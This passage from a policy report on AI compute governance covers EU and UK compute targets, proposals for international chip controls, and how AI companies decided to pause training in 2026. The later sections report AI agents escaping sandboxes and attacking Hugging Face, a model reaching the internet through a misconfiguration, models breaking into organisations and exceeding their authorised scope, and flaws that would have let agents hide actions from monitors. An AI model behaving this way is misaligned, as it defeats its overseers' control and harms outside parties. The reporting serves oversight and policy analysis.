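Reaching the 20 percent target wouldn't necessarily provide AI processors either. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, the largest new project under the Act, will make older types of chip, mostly for cars and industry. These chips count towards the target, but gigafactories cannot use them.

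The auditors recommended that the Commission urgently check whether its targets were realistic and start preparing a new strategy. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration calling for a revised law, usually known as Chips Act 2.0, with faster approvals, better-aligned funding and more investment in skills. The Commission put the revision in its work programme for 2026. The requested changes would remove some obstacles, but they would not on their own make anyone responsible for meeting the 20 percent market-share goal. To do that, the revision would have to give one body control over a large part of the money or replace that goal with something the Commission can deliver, such as a number of pilot production lines.

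### The United Kingdom's single department

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets the targets for compute. Its Compute Roadmap of July 2025 contains three main figures for 2030:

- 420 "AI exaflops" of publicly funded computing for research, twenty times the level in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second);
- at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI across the country;
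- at least 500 megawatts in each AI Growth Zone, with at least one zone above a gigawatt.

The department can largely deliver the research computers itself because it can pay for them. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, provides 21 AI exaflops from 5,448 chips, so meeting the target would take roughly 109,000 chips of the same type, about the minimum number for one large EU gigafactory.

The 6 gigawatts is more like the European chip target because private companies have to build most of it. Growth Zones are areas where the government helps developers get planning permission and a grid connection sooner. The government announced the first in January 2025, at Culham in Oxfordshire, and has since added zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. The department can make a site more attractive but cannot order a company to install chips there.

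The same department houses the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. The institute depends on developers' cooperation because no law entitles it to see a model, delay its release or fine its developer. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but did not introduce a bill in its first year in office.

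Sharing a minister has produced one clear link between capacity and safety. The government gave the institute priority access to its research computers, so expanding public compute can directly help safety research. EuroHPC could similarly reserve part of the EU's computing time for the AI Office's model evaluations.

The closest thing to a link with private capacity is a voluntary memorandum that Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, signed with OpenAI in July 2025. It covered possible investment in British AI infrastructure, including Growth Zones, and an exchange of technical information with the institute. But it did not make OpenAI's access to a zone depend on sharing that information or on the institute's findings.

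No published decision about a Growth Zone appears to refer to the institute's test results. The government chose sites mainly for their power supply, land, planning prospects and local support. A minister may still have privately considered test results when choosing sites. A minister who hopes a company will invest billions also has a reason to play down a bad test result, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

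The minister could create a formal link without a new law by offering the government's help with grid connections only to Growth Zone developers whose tenants let the institute test their frontier models. The institute still couldn't stop a model that did badly, but the government could withdraw its help if a tenant refused the tests. This threat would be strongest before the site was connected to the grid.

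## Proposals for international bodies that grant or limit access to chips

The EU and the UK can set rules for AI companies on their own territory, but developers can avoid those rules by building in another country. Several researchers have therefore proposed international bodies that would decide which countries and companies get advanced chips. Some would reward safe development with chips and let the world's compute keep growing. Others would cap the size of training runs or the number of chips. None of these bodies exists yet, and engineers are still developing some of the chip-checking methods that the strictest proposals rely on.

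### Belfield's four institutions

Most of the proposals borrow from the control of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield adapted this system to AI by proposing four institutions that each use access to chips to persuade companies or countries to take part.

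| Institution | Job | How chips act as the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| National rules above a compute threshold | Check large training runs and the models they produce | A company that refuses oversight may not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips |
| International AI Agency | Set common standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI | A country that the agency finds compliant can import chips |
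| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop large exports of advanced chips to countries that are not compliant | Members keep their own access |
| Allied public-private project | Train the largest models at a shared, well-guarded site | The project gets the newest chips first |

Under the national rules, companies would at first only have to notify the government of very large training runs. Later they might need a risk assessment or even approval before starting one. Regulators would also inspect data centres and decide whether a model was safe enough to release. To look for hidden training runs, an auditor could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers too slowly, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor can run this test without seeing what the chip is computing.

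The International AI Agency would have a dual mandate, which Belfield copied from the IAEA. The conflict between its two goals should be milder than it was at the Atomic Energy Commission, because the agency would not own data centres or have a construction schedule to meet. But it might still be lenient with a country that was threatening to leave.

The agency could report a violation but would need the Secure Chips Agreement to punish one. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would work because chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The agreement would cover only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimate at about one in 400,000 of all chips. It could begin with a registry of sales and transfers, based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

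### The allied project and its five phases

Belfield's fourth proposed institution is an allied project that would build data centres itself. He compared it with private projects and a purely national one on seven qualities, and ranked it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranked it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility, which may matter most. These rankings are his own judgements.

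The project would develop in five phases:

1. **Agreement on a pilot.** The governments settle the funding, location and private partners. Companies will already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project commits to buying the next one.
2. **Pilot.** The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, testing it before, during and after training. Users in member countries reach the model through central servers, or licensed organisations receive copies of its weights.
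3. **Gradual growth.** If the pilot succeeds, the members can buy the next generation of chips and build a larger cluster. They face the same decision again every year or two.
4. **Folding in other projects.** Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, for a set period. Private developers can join it, build on its models or train smaller ones.
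5. **Agreements with adversaries.** The project shares some information about its training runs with rivals such as China, and may let them inspect it, but does not let them join.

The third phase expands in large steps, but the members can stop between them. Belfield estimates that a cluster of a million H100 processors would need about 1 gigawatt and cost $10–100 billion, and that the next generation would need 3 to 8 gigawatts and cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the pilot costs $30 billion and its successor $300 billion, waiting for the pilot's results means the members risk $30 billion on a bad design instead of $330 billion.

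Belfield does not precisely define a successful pilot. A cluster could be completed on time and used to train an impressive model that then failed its safety tests. Unless the founding agreement specified which of these results determined success, members who had already spent $30 billion would have a strong reason to call the pilot a success.

One of his arguments for the project has also weakened. In 2024 he expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies, so they would want governments to share the cost. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now plan to spend that much combined in a single year. They need government money less, though they may still want government help with land, power and security.

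The allies would have less control than the project's name suggests. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting them. Their leverage would come from being able to leave and take their money, engineers or chipmaking equipment with them.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a single agreement in place of Belfield's separate institutions, without a joint project. (Both men were co-authors of the paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through compute.) Members would make three commitments:

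- to regulate frontier AI at home;
- to share its benefits, especially with poorer members;
- to keep high-risk AI, and the chips needed to make it, away from countries outside the agreement.

The commitments support each other. Countries that accept burdensome safety rules get access to chips in return, and countries outside the agreement cannot easily attract developers with laxer rules because they lack the chips.

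O'Keefe would use compute mainly to identify which developers to monitor. Tests of their models would then determine which rules applied. If a model had dangerous abilities, it would need safeguards and might face limits on its release. Other models would fall outside the agreement, and each country could regulate them as it liked.

The benefits could include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the scheme from the start, but he also worries that a country could collect the benefits and then leave. A country that had received 10,000 chips, for example, would keep them. The other members could cut off a country's time on a data centre abroad, but that power would also make the country less independent.

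An international organisation would write the safety standards, and members would put them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review each other, and powerful states would apply pressure. A country that still did not comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

Expulsion would be hard to use against a country that the others depend on. Expelling the Netherlands, for example, would endanger everyone's supply, because it is home to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. O'Keefe also expects his plan to work best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be reluctant to regulate their own projects strictly.

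### Proposals to cap or halt growth

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, called a Compute Pause Button, that would let governments halt large training runs everywhere. Most of its authors are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They prefer a compute limit to a safety test as the trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of. One limit they mention is 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

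An expert panel would lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less compute. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations and a new model matched the best older model on a broad set of benchmarks with a quarter of the compute, the panel could cut the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁴. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the limit to track a fixed level of danger. Belfield instead expects his threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only the few largest developers.

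One way to enforce the limit is to license each chip for a certain amount of work. Suppose a licence allows 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of full speed would use it up in about 29 days. The owner would then have to ask for a new licence, and without one the chip would slow sharply or stop. A pause would therefore take up to a month to reach every chip. It would also stop harmless work on those chips, unless the regulator could tell what each one was doing.

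Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas, which would give governments control over the world's output of AI chips. Governments would divide a global quota among chip-producing countries and adjust it for risk, demand and existing stockpiles. The US Drug Enforcement Administration already sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. A lower quota would slow growth in the chip supply but would not affect chips already in data centres.

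The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe, went further. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations;
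- require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring;
- restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing AI models, but new ones would be limited to about a twentieth of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A council of member governments would oversee a technical body that revises the thresholds as AI methods change.

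The figure of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could break the ban only very slowly.

### A larger cluster after a failed test

Suppose a Canadian company has 100,000 advanced chips and wants to buy 100,000 more. Its newest model has just failed a safety test by giving competent help with an attack on a power grid. Under Belfield's design, the request would go through three stages:

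1. The Canadian regulator would decide whether the company could continue. It would need the test results, the company's plan for fixing the model, a risk assessment for the next training run and evidence that the site was secure. It could demand more tests or safeguards, or refuse.
2. The International AI Agency would check whether the regulator had followed the common standards. For this it would need the regulator's records, reports on how the company used its chips, and perhaps its own inspection of the data centre.
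3. The chip-exporting countries would allow the sale if the agency had found Canada compliant. If the regulator had ignored the failed test, they could withhold advanced chips until Canada corrected the problem.

The failed test does not automatically block the purchase. A company that repaired its model could still double its cluster. But if Canada lost its access to chips, Canadian companies with safe models would lose theirs too. Belfield does not describe a way for those companies to appeal. If the cluster belonged to the allied project, the US government would probably make the final decision.

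Under MIRI's draft, the company could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations on either the old cluster or the larger one, even if its last model had passed. To check how many chips the company had, where they came from and what they were running, inspectors would need records of each chip, access to the site and proof that the work was permitted.

If a model trained below the limit failed the test, the limit was probably too high, and the technical body would have grounds to lower it for everyone. A failure by a model trained before the agreement would be little evidence about the new limit. Under MIRI's rule, inspectors would mainly have to count, which is easier than judging a company's safety plan, but the rule would also block a larger model that was safe.

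### Which checks work now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to being ready for use. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, trade data, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by timed signals |
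| Needs research | Secure counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A lock that several governments must open before a training run can start |

Some checks appear in more than one category because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of published research, not a survey of engineers.

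Ansari concludes that the checks an international treaty needs most are also the least ready. That is true of secure counters and proof of training, but physical inspections and electricity monitoring work now, and Ansari rates both as a strong fit for a treaty. Inspectors could therefore start with large, declared data centres while engineers worked on the other checks.

Existing software can tell AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. If inspectors used it on 1,000 computing jobs, ten of which were AI training, and it was right 95 percent of the time for both kinds, it would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others. Inspectors would have to investigate about five false alarms for every real case.

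The H100 already has counters for its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A more secure design would seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out, issues signed records of the work, and erases its secret keys if someone opens the case. Ansari found no sign that anyone had built such a device and tested it against physical attack.

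Al Ramiah and colleagues say companies could introduce chip licences within a year by updating firmware, while Ansari puts licences enforced by hardware in the research category. These claims are compatible, because a firmware licence would work well enough on a company that mostly obeys the rules but would be weak against a government with the chips in its own laboratory.

A treaty may not need tamper-proof chips. Ansari thinks it would be enough if inspectors could find traces of tampering, and even a government with excellent laboratories would struggle to modify thousands of chips one at a time. A flaw secretly added to the design or at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

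The larger problem may be that secure controls on chips would arrive too late. Ansari cites estimates that the controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The United States and its allies would lose their leverage over chip production by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

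### Objections to the proposals

Withholding chips works only if the buyer cannot get them elsewhere. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own supply. Ansari found that later assessments disagree. According to one, China is generations behind in key manufacturing equipment; according to another, its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. Strict controls may also encourage a rival to develop its own chips faster.

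O'Keefe would make evasion harder by coordinating controls on large-scale cloud computing as well as on chips and the machines that make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track specialised materials and packaging equipment to prevent anyone from building a secret chip factory. MIRI's draft would make China a leader of the agreement, which would remove the need to keep China behind but would require more political agreement than exists.

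A country could also hide a cluster, but Belfield argues that random audits would probably detect it because frontier training needs so many chips. Suppose a country has secretly moved 5,000 of its 100,000 registered chips. An inspector who asks to see 100 of the registered chips, chosen at random, has a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. But the audit would not cover chips that never entered the registry, which could include many of those sold before the registry began.

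O'Keefe would add peer reviews and national intelligence services, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow surprise inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These methods should be good at finding a secret gigawatt data centre, but they would have more trouble finding training runs near MIRI's limit. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations and drew an average of only 150 kilowatts. Inspectors could not rely on electricity use to find a site that small, which is why MIRI's draft depends so heavily on tracking chips.

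Hidden training can also be split between several sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) on computers spread across continents. One project exchanged updates between sites only every 38 minutes. Ansari notes that nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with frontier training.

More efficient algorithms would weaken all the proposals. Belfield concedes that his institutions would be much less useful if algorithms improved quickly. O'Keefe's plan is less affected because it tests what a model can do, but it still relies on compute to find the models to test. The panel in the Pause Button proposal would keep lowering the compute limit. If efficiency doubled every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and the rules would cover many more universities and ordinary businesses.

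MIRI's draft would restrict research to slow algorithmic progress. This answers the objection most directly, but it is probably the draft's hardest provision to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what a researcher is thinking about.

All four proposals could also concentrate power. Belfield admits that his allied project might reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to one. He argues that cost has already concentrated the industry, and that Congress, the courts and the allies could oversee the project. Their oversight is a fairly weak safeguard if the US government makes the decisions and controls access to the newest chips.

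O'Keefe proposes that members agree on procedures to restrain the most powerful members, and would leave regulation to national governments. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of the controls and requiring several parties to approve the most sensitive decisions. Under MIRI's draft, no country could gain an advantage by training a larger model, but inspectors would have authority over nearly all serious AI computing. The two leading countries would presumably have great influence over those inspectors.

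Poorer countries have reason to expect unequal access. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies but limited exports to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply, but the idea of ranking countries survived. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to keep helping Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates build data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute, a condition that a country could fail even if it met every safety standard.

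Belfield accepts that his agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. He replies that it would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify, and that his agency would share benefits. O'Keefe gives the fullest answer by making benefit-sharing a duty of membership, though he does not specify how large the benefits should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues would offer poorer countries money and technical help with verification, which would make the rules easier to follow but would not give them more chips. MIRI's draft applies the same training limits to all members, but countries that already have powerful models and large data centres would keep much of their advantage.

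### The US-China dialogue

These proposals differ most on China's role. Belfield expects his agency to begin without China, O'Keefe leaves open whether China would be a member, and MIRI's draft cannot work unless China takes part.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

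Neither government's account of the September agreement appears to include inspections or limits on chips, data centres or training runs. An incident channel could still be useful for Belfield's fifth phase, in which rivals share selected safety findings without sharing their models. American chip policy is moving away from a joint arrangement. According to Eastland's report on the Chip Security Act, on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add two bills to the annual defence bill that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If Congress passes them, China will have another reason to build its own supply.

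## AI companies: who commits to capacity and who can stop a training run

With no international body in place, most of the people who can stop a training run today work for the company doing the training. OpenAI halted its most advanced training twice in 2026, each time after its AI models got past the barriers meant to contain them. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training. None of these pauses appears to have delayed a data centre or an order for chips.

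### Who runs compute and who runs safety

Companies announce these appointments piecemeal, and some of the people below may have moved since.

| Company | Compute | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sachin Katti, hired from Intel in November 2025, and president Greg Brockman | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research, who leads safety and alignment |
| Anthropic | Rahul Patil, chief technology officer since October 2025, who reports to president Daniela Amodei | Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024 |
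| Google | Amin Vahdat, chief technologist for AI infrastructure since December 2025, who reports to chief executive Sundar Pichai | Review councils at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross, chosen in January 2026 to lead a unit called Meta Compute | Senior leaders, whom Meta's 2025 safety framework does not name |

Glaese's job title comes from Forkast. The companies' safety frameworks do not disclose whom she or Kaplan reports to. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the officers who may propose changes to its safety rules, including the heads of safety systems, preparedness and information security. It does not cover who buys compute or whether a safety finding should affect a purchase. At all four companies, the chief executive is the only person clearly responsible for both buying compute and safety.

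### From a test result to a pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, sets out a formal route:

1. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.
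3. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical, the more dangerous level, also needs them during development.
4. The SAG assesses the safeguards and recommends going ahead, testing further or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In practice this means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

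A High rating can therefore delay a release, but ordinarily only a Critical rating can delay training. The SAG cannot stop anything itself. It advises the chief executive, who is also responsible for OpenAI's compute contracts, much as the reactor safeguards committee advised the AEC's commissioners about the Fermi reactor. Under the framework, the SAG's recommendations are also meant to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible for small problems but biases the panel towards letting work continue.

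The board's committee is more independent. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. When Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, the terms allowed the committee to require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. It is less clear whether the committee could halt a training run. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but that would be a slow way to stop a run.

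California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the document it wrote to comply with that law and the EU's rules, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Staff must present the board's committee with material changes "for oversight", a weaker requirement than getting its approval.

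OpenAI now has a much faster route for emergencies, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch models during training for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

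This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the Columbia board wanted NASA to do. It also gives stop authority to people on call instead of an executive who must weigh a delay against a release date. OpenAI later built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If the August alert times still apply, nearly all the delay comes from noticing and judging the problem.

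At other companies, too, senior people inside the company make the final decisions. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, these were chief executive Dario Amodei and Kaplan. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. At Google DeepMind, when a model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of the internal councils must approve a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares these arrangements.

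### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. OpenAI then stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so RL often involves giving the model tools.

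Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted jobs one by one as they met stricter rules on isolation and monitoring. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, Glaese said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," Forkast reported.

OpenAI extended the hold on its largest planned RL run, partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because of a finding on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating in hacking for Astra, its next flagship model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

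Of the four decisions, this one most resembles the formal route, though the rules were not quite ready for it. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still promising an update. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September it announced that it had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

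The September pause began on the 20th, just over three weeks after the large run restarted. A research model in training used an error in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet, even though OpenAI had spent the summer redesigning its network so that no single compromise would let a model out. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools, a broader halt than the August pause.

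OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, when it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed those flaws and said it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That claim does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

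OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in October. By 28 September it had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

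The earlier version of Astra had done well on a similar question. OpenAI built a test around the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, went after the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. A good result for one version evidently does not carry over to the next, which is a reason to test each version before release even if the previous one passed.

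OpenAI has not publicly named the person who made any of these four decisions, and its accounts use "we". Under the framework, the final decision belongs to the chief executive or his delegate, but the first response to an incident could equally have come from the teams on call. The only further detail in the November post is that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee asked for a pause, approved one afterwards or was only told about it.

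### Anthropic's pause and the pledge it dropped

In July 2026 Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 19 August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments (sets of practice tasks and the software in which a model attempts them).

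Anthropic's pause looks narrower than OpenAI's. A company that withdraws its riskiest exercises can presumably continue the rest of a training run. Withdrawing them is cheaper than stopping the whole run, and is reasonable if the company knows which exercises are risky.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had cut back a broader promise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

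The argument for the change is IFP's race problem, in which a careful developer who stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But the exception applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

OpenAI's framework has an exception too, but with more conditions. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, and relaxing must not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also disclose the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

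Anthropic paused some training a few months after it withdrew its written pledge, so the pledge did not reliably predict whether the company would stop for a few weeks. Neither company has yet tried a pause of six months or a year. Pledges probably matter more for pauses that long, because a company could lose its place in the market.

### What a two-week pause costs

IFP's older estimate for H100 chips put the hardware cost at $11,250 per chip per year. If a company leaves 100,000 such chips idle for two weeks, it wastes

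100,000 × $11,250 × 14/365 ≈ $43 million

The cluster cost about $4.5 billion to build at IFP's price of $45,000 per chip, so the pause wastes about 1 percent of that. Newer chips cost more. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips its pauses affected, though it described "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone had probably used $4–15 million of computing.

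The loss is $43 million if the chips sit idle, but they could run older models, smaller experiments or safety tests during the pause. If four-fifths of the chips move to equally valuable work, the loss falls to about $9 million. If all of them move to work worth half as much, it is about $22 million. Chips are easier to reassign when a pause covers one training run than when it covers everything the company's best models do with tools.

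Missed revenue can push the cost well above $43 million. If the paused run would have produced a model that adds $5 billion a year in sales, a two-week delay postpones about $190 million of those sales. The company also postpones the expense of serving those customers, and it may get the sales later. But if a rival releases a better model on a fixed date, the company's model leads the market for two fewer weeks, and the company permanently loses some of that revenue.

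Permanent safeguards can cost more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. A company with 100,000 chips doing monitored work would therefore need roughly 20,000 more, which would cost $225 million a year. That is more than the cost of five two-week pauses of all 100,000 chips. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about the cost of idling those chips for eight hours.

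Compute contracts are much larger, and they run for years. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and days later it agreed to buy $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. That November, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Spread evenly, the Amazon contract costs OpenAI about $208 million every two weeks. The detailed terms are private, but contracts like these normally require the customer to pay for reserved capacity even when the capacity is idle.

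A pause in training therefore saves a company very little, and the company has a reason to restart because it still has bills to pay. In the multitask model, the commitments raise the reward for capacity. A company can still afford to pause, since a pause costs a few tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the contracts. The greater danger is that a company promises its suppliers so much money that it needs each new model to come out on time.

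A fair argument against tying capacity to safety findings is that monitoring and testing need a lot of computing, so a company that has just found that its model is dangerous may want more chips for a while.

### Evaluators, safety cases and the White House Accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside experts work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a dangerous result before release and check whether managers had described it honestly. Neither company appears to have published terms that would let the evaluators halt a training run.

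Such access allowed two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to find several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an outside review earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. An evaluator with the authority to stop training could have insisted on verifying the fixes before it resumed.

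OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring a safety case before a company continues any frontier RL run, rather than waiting until deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under OpenAI's proposal, the documentation would cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of past misbehaviour.

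In September OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. These rules can delay both training and release, and work stops by default until someone justifies continuing.

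The weakness of OpenAI's safety cases is that the company both writes and judges them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) noted that developers and regulators still needed the capacity to review such documents. A reviewer who knows less than the author may find a bad safety case convincing. The embedded evaluators could help if OpenAI gave them the drafts and published their objections.

The White House Accord covers more companies but calls for less. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could report that a company had ignored its own rules, and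 the board committee could then stop a release if the company had given it that power. The known terms do not call for Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, to sell fewer of them or to refuse a customer who fails an audit.

| Outside check | Can it delay training? | Can it delay a release? | Can it delay spending on capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only by persuading the company | Only by persuading the company | No |
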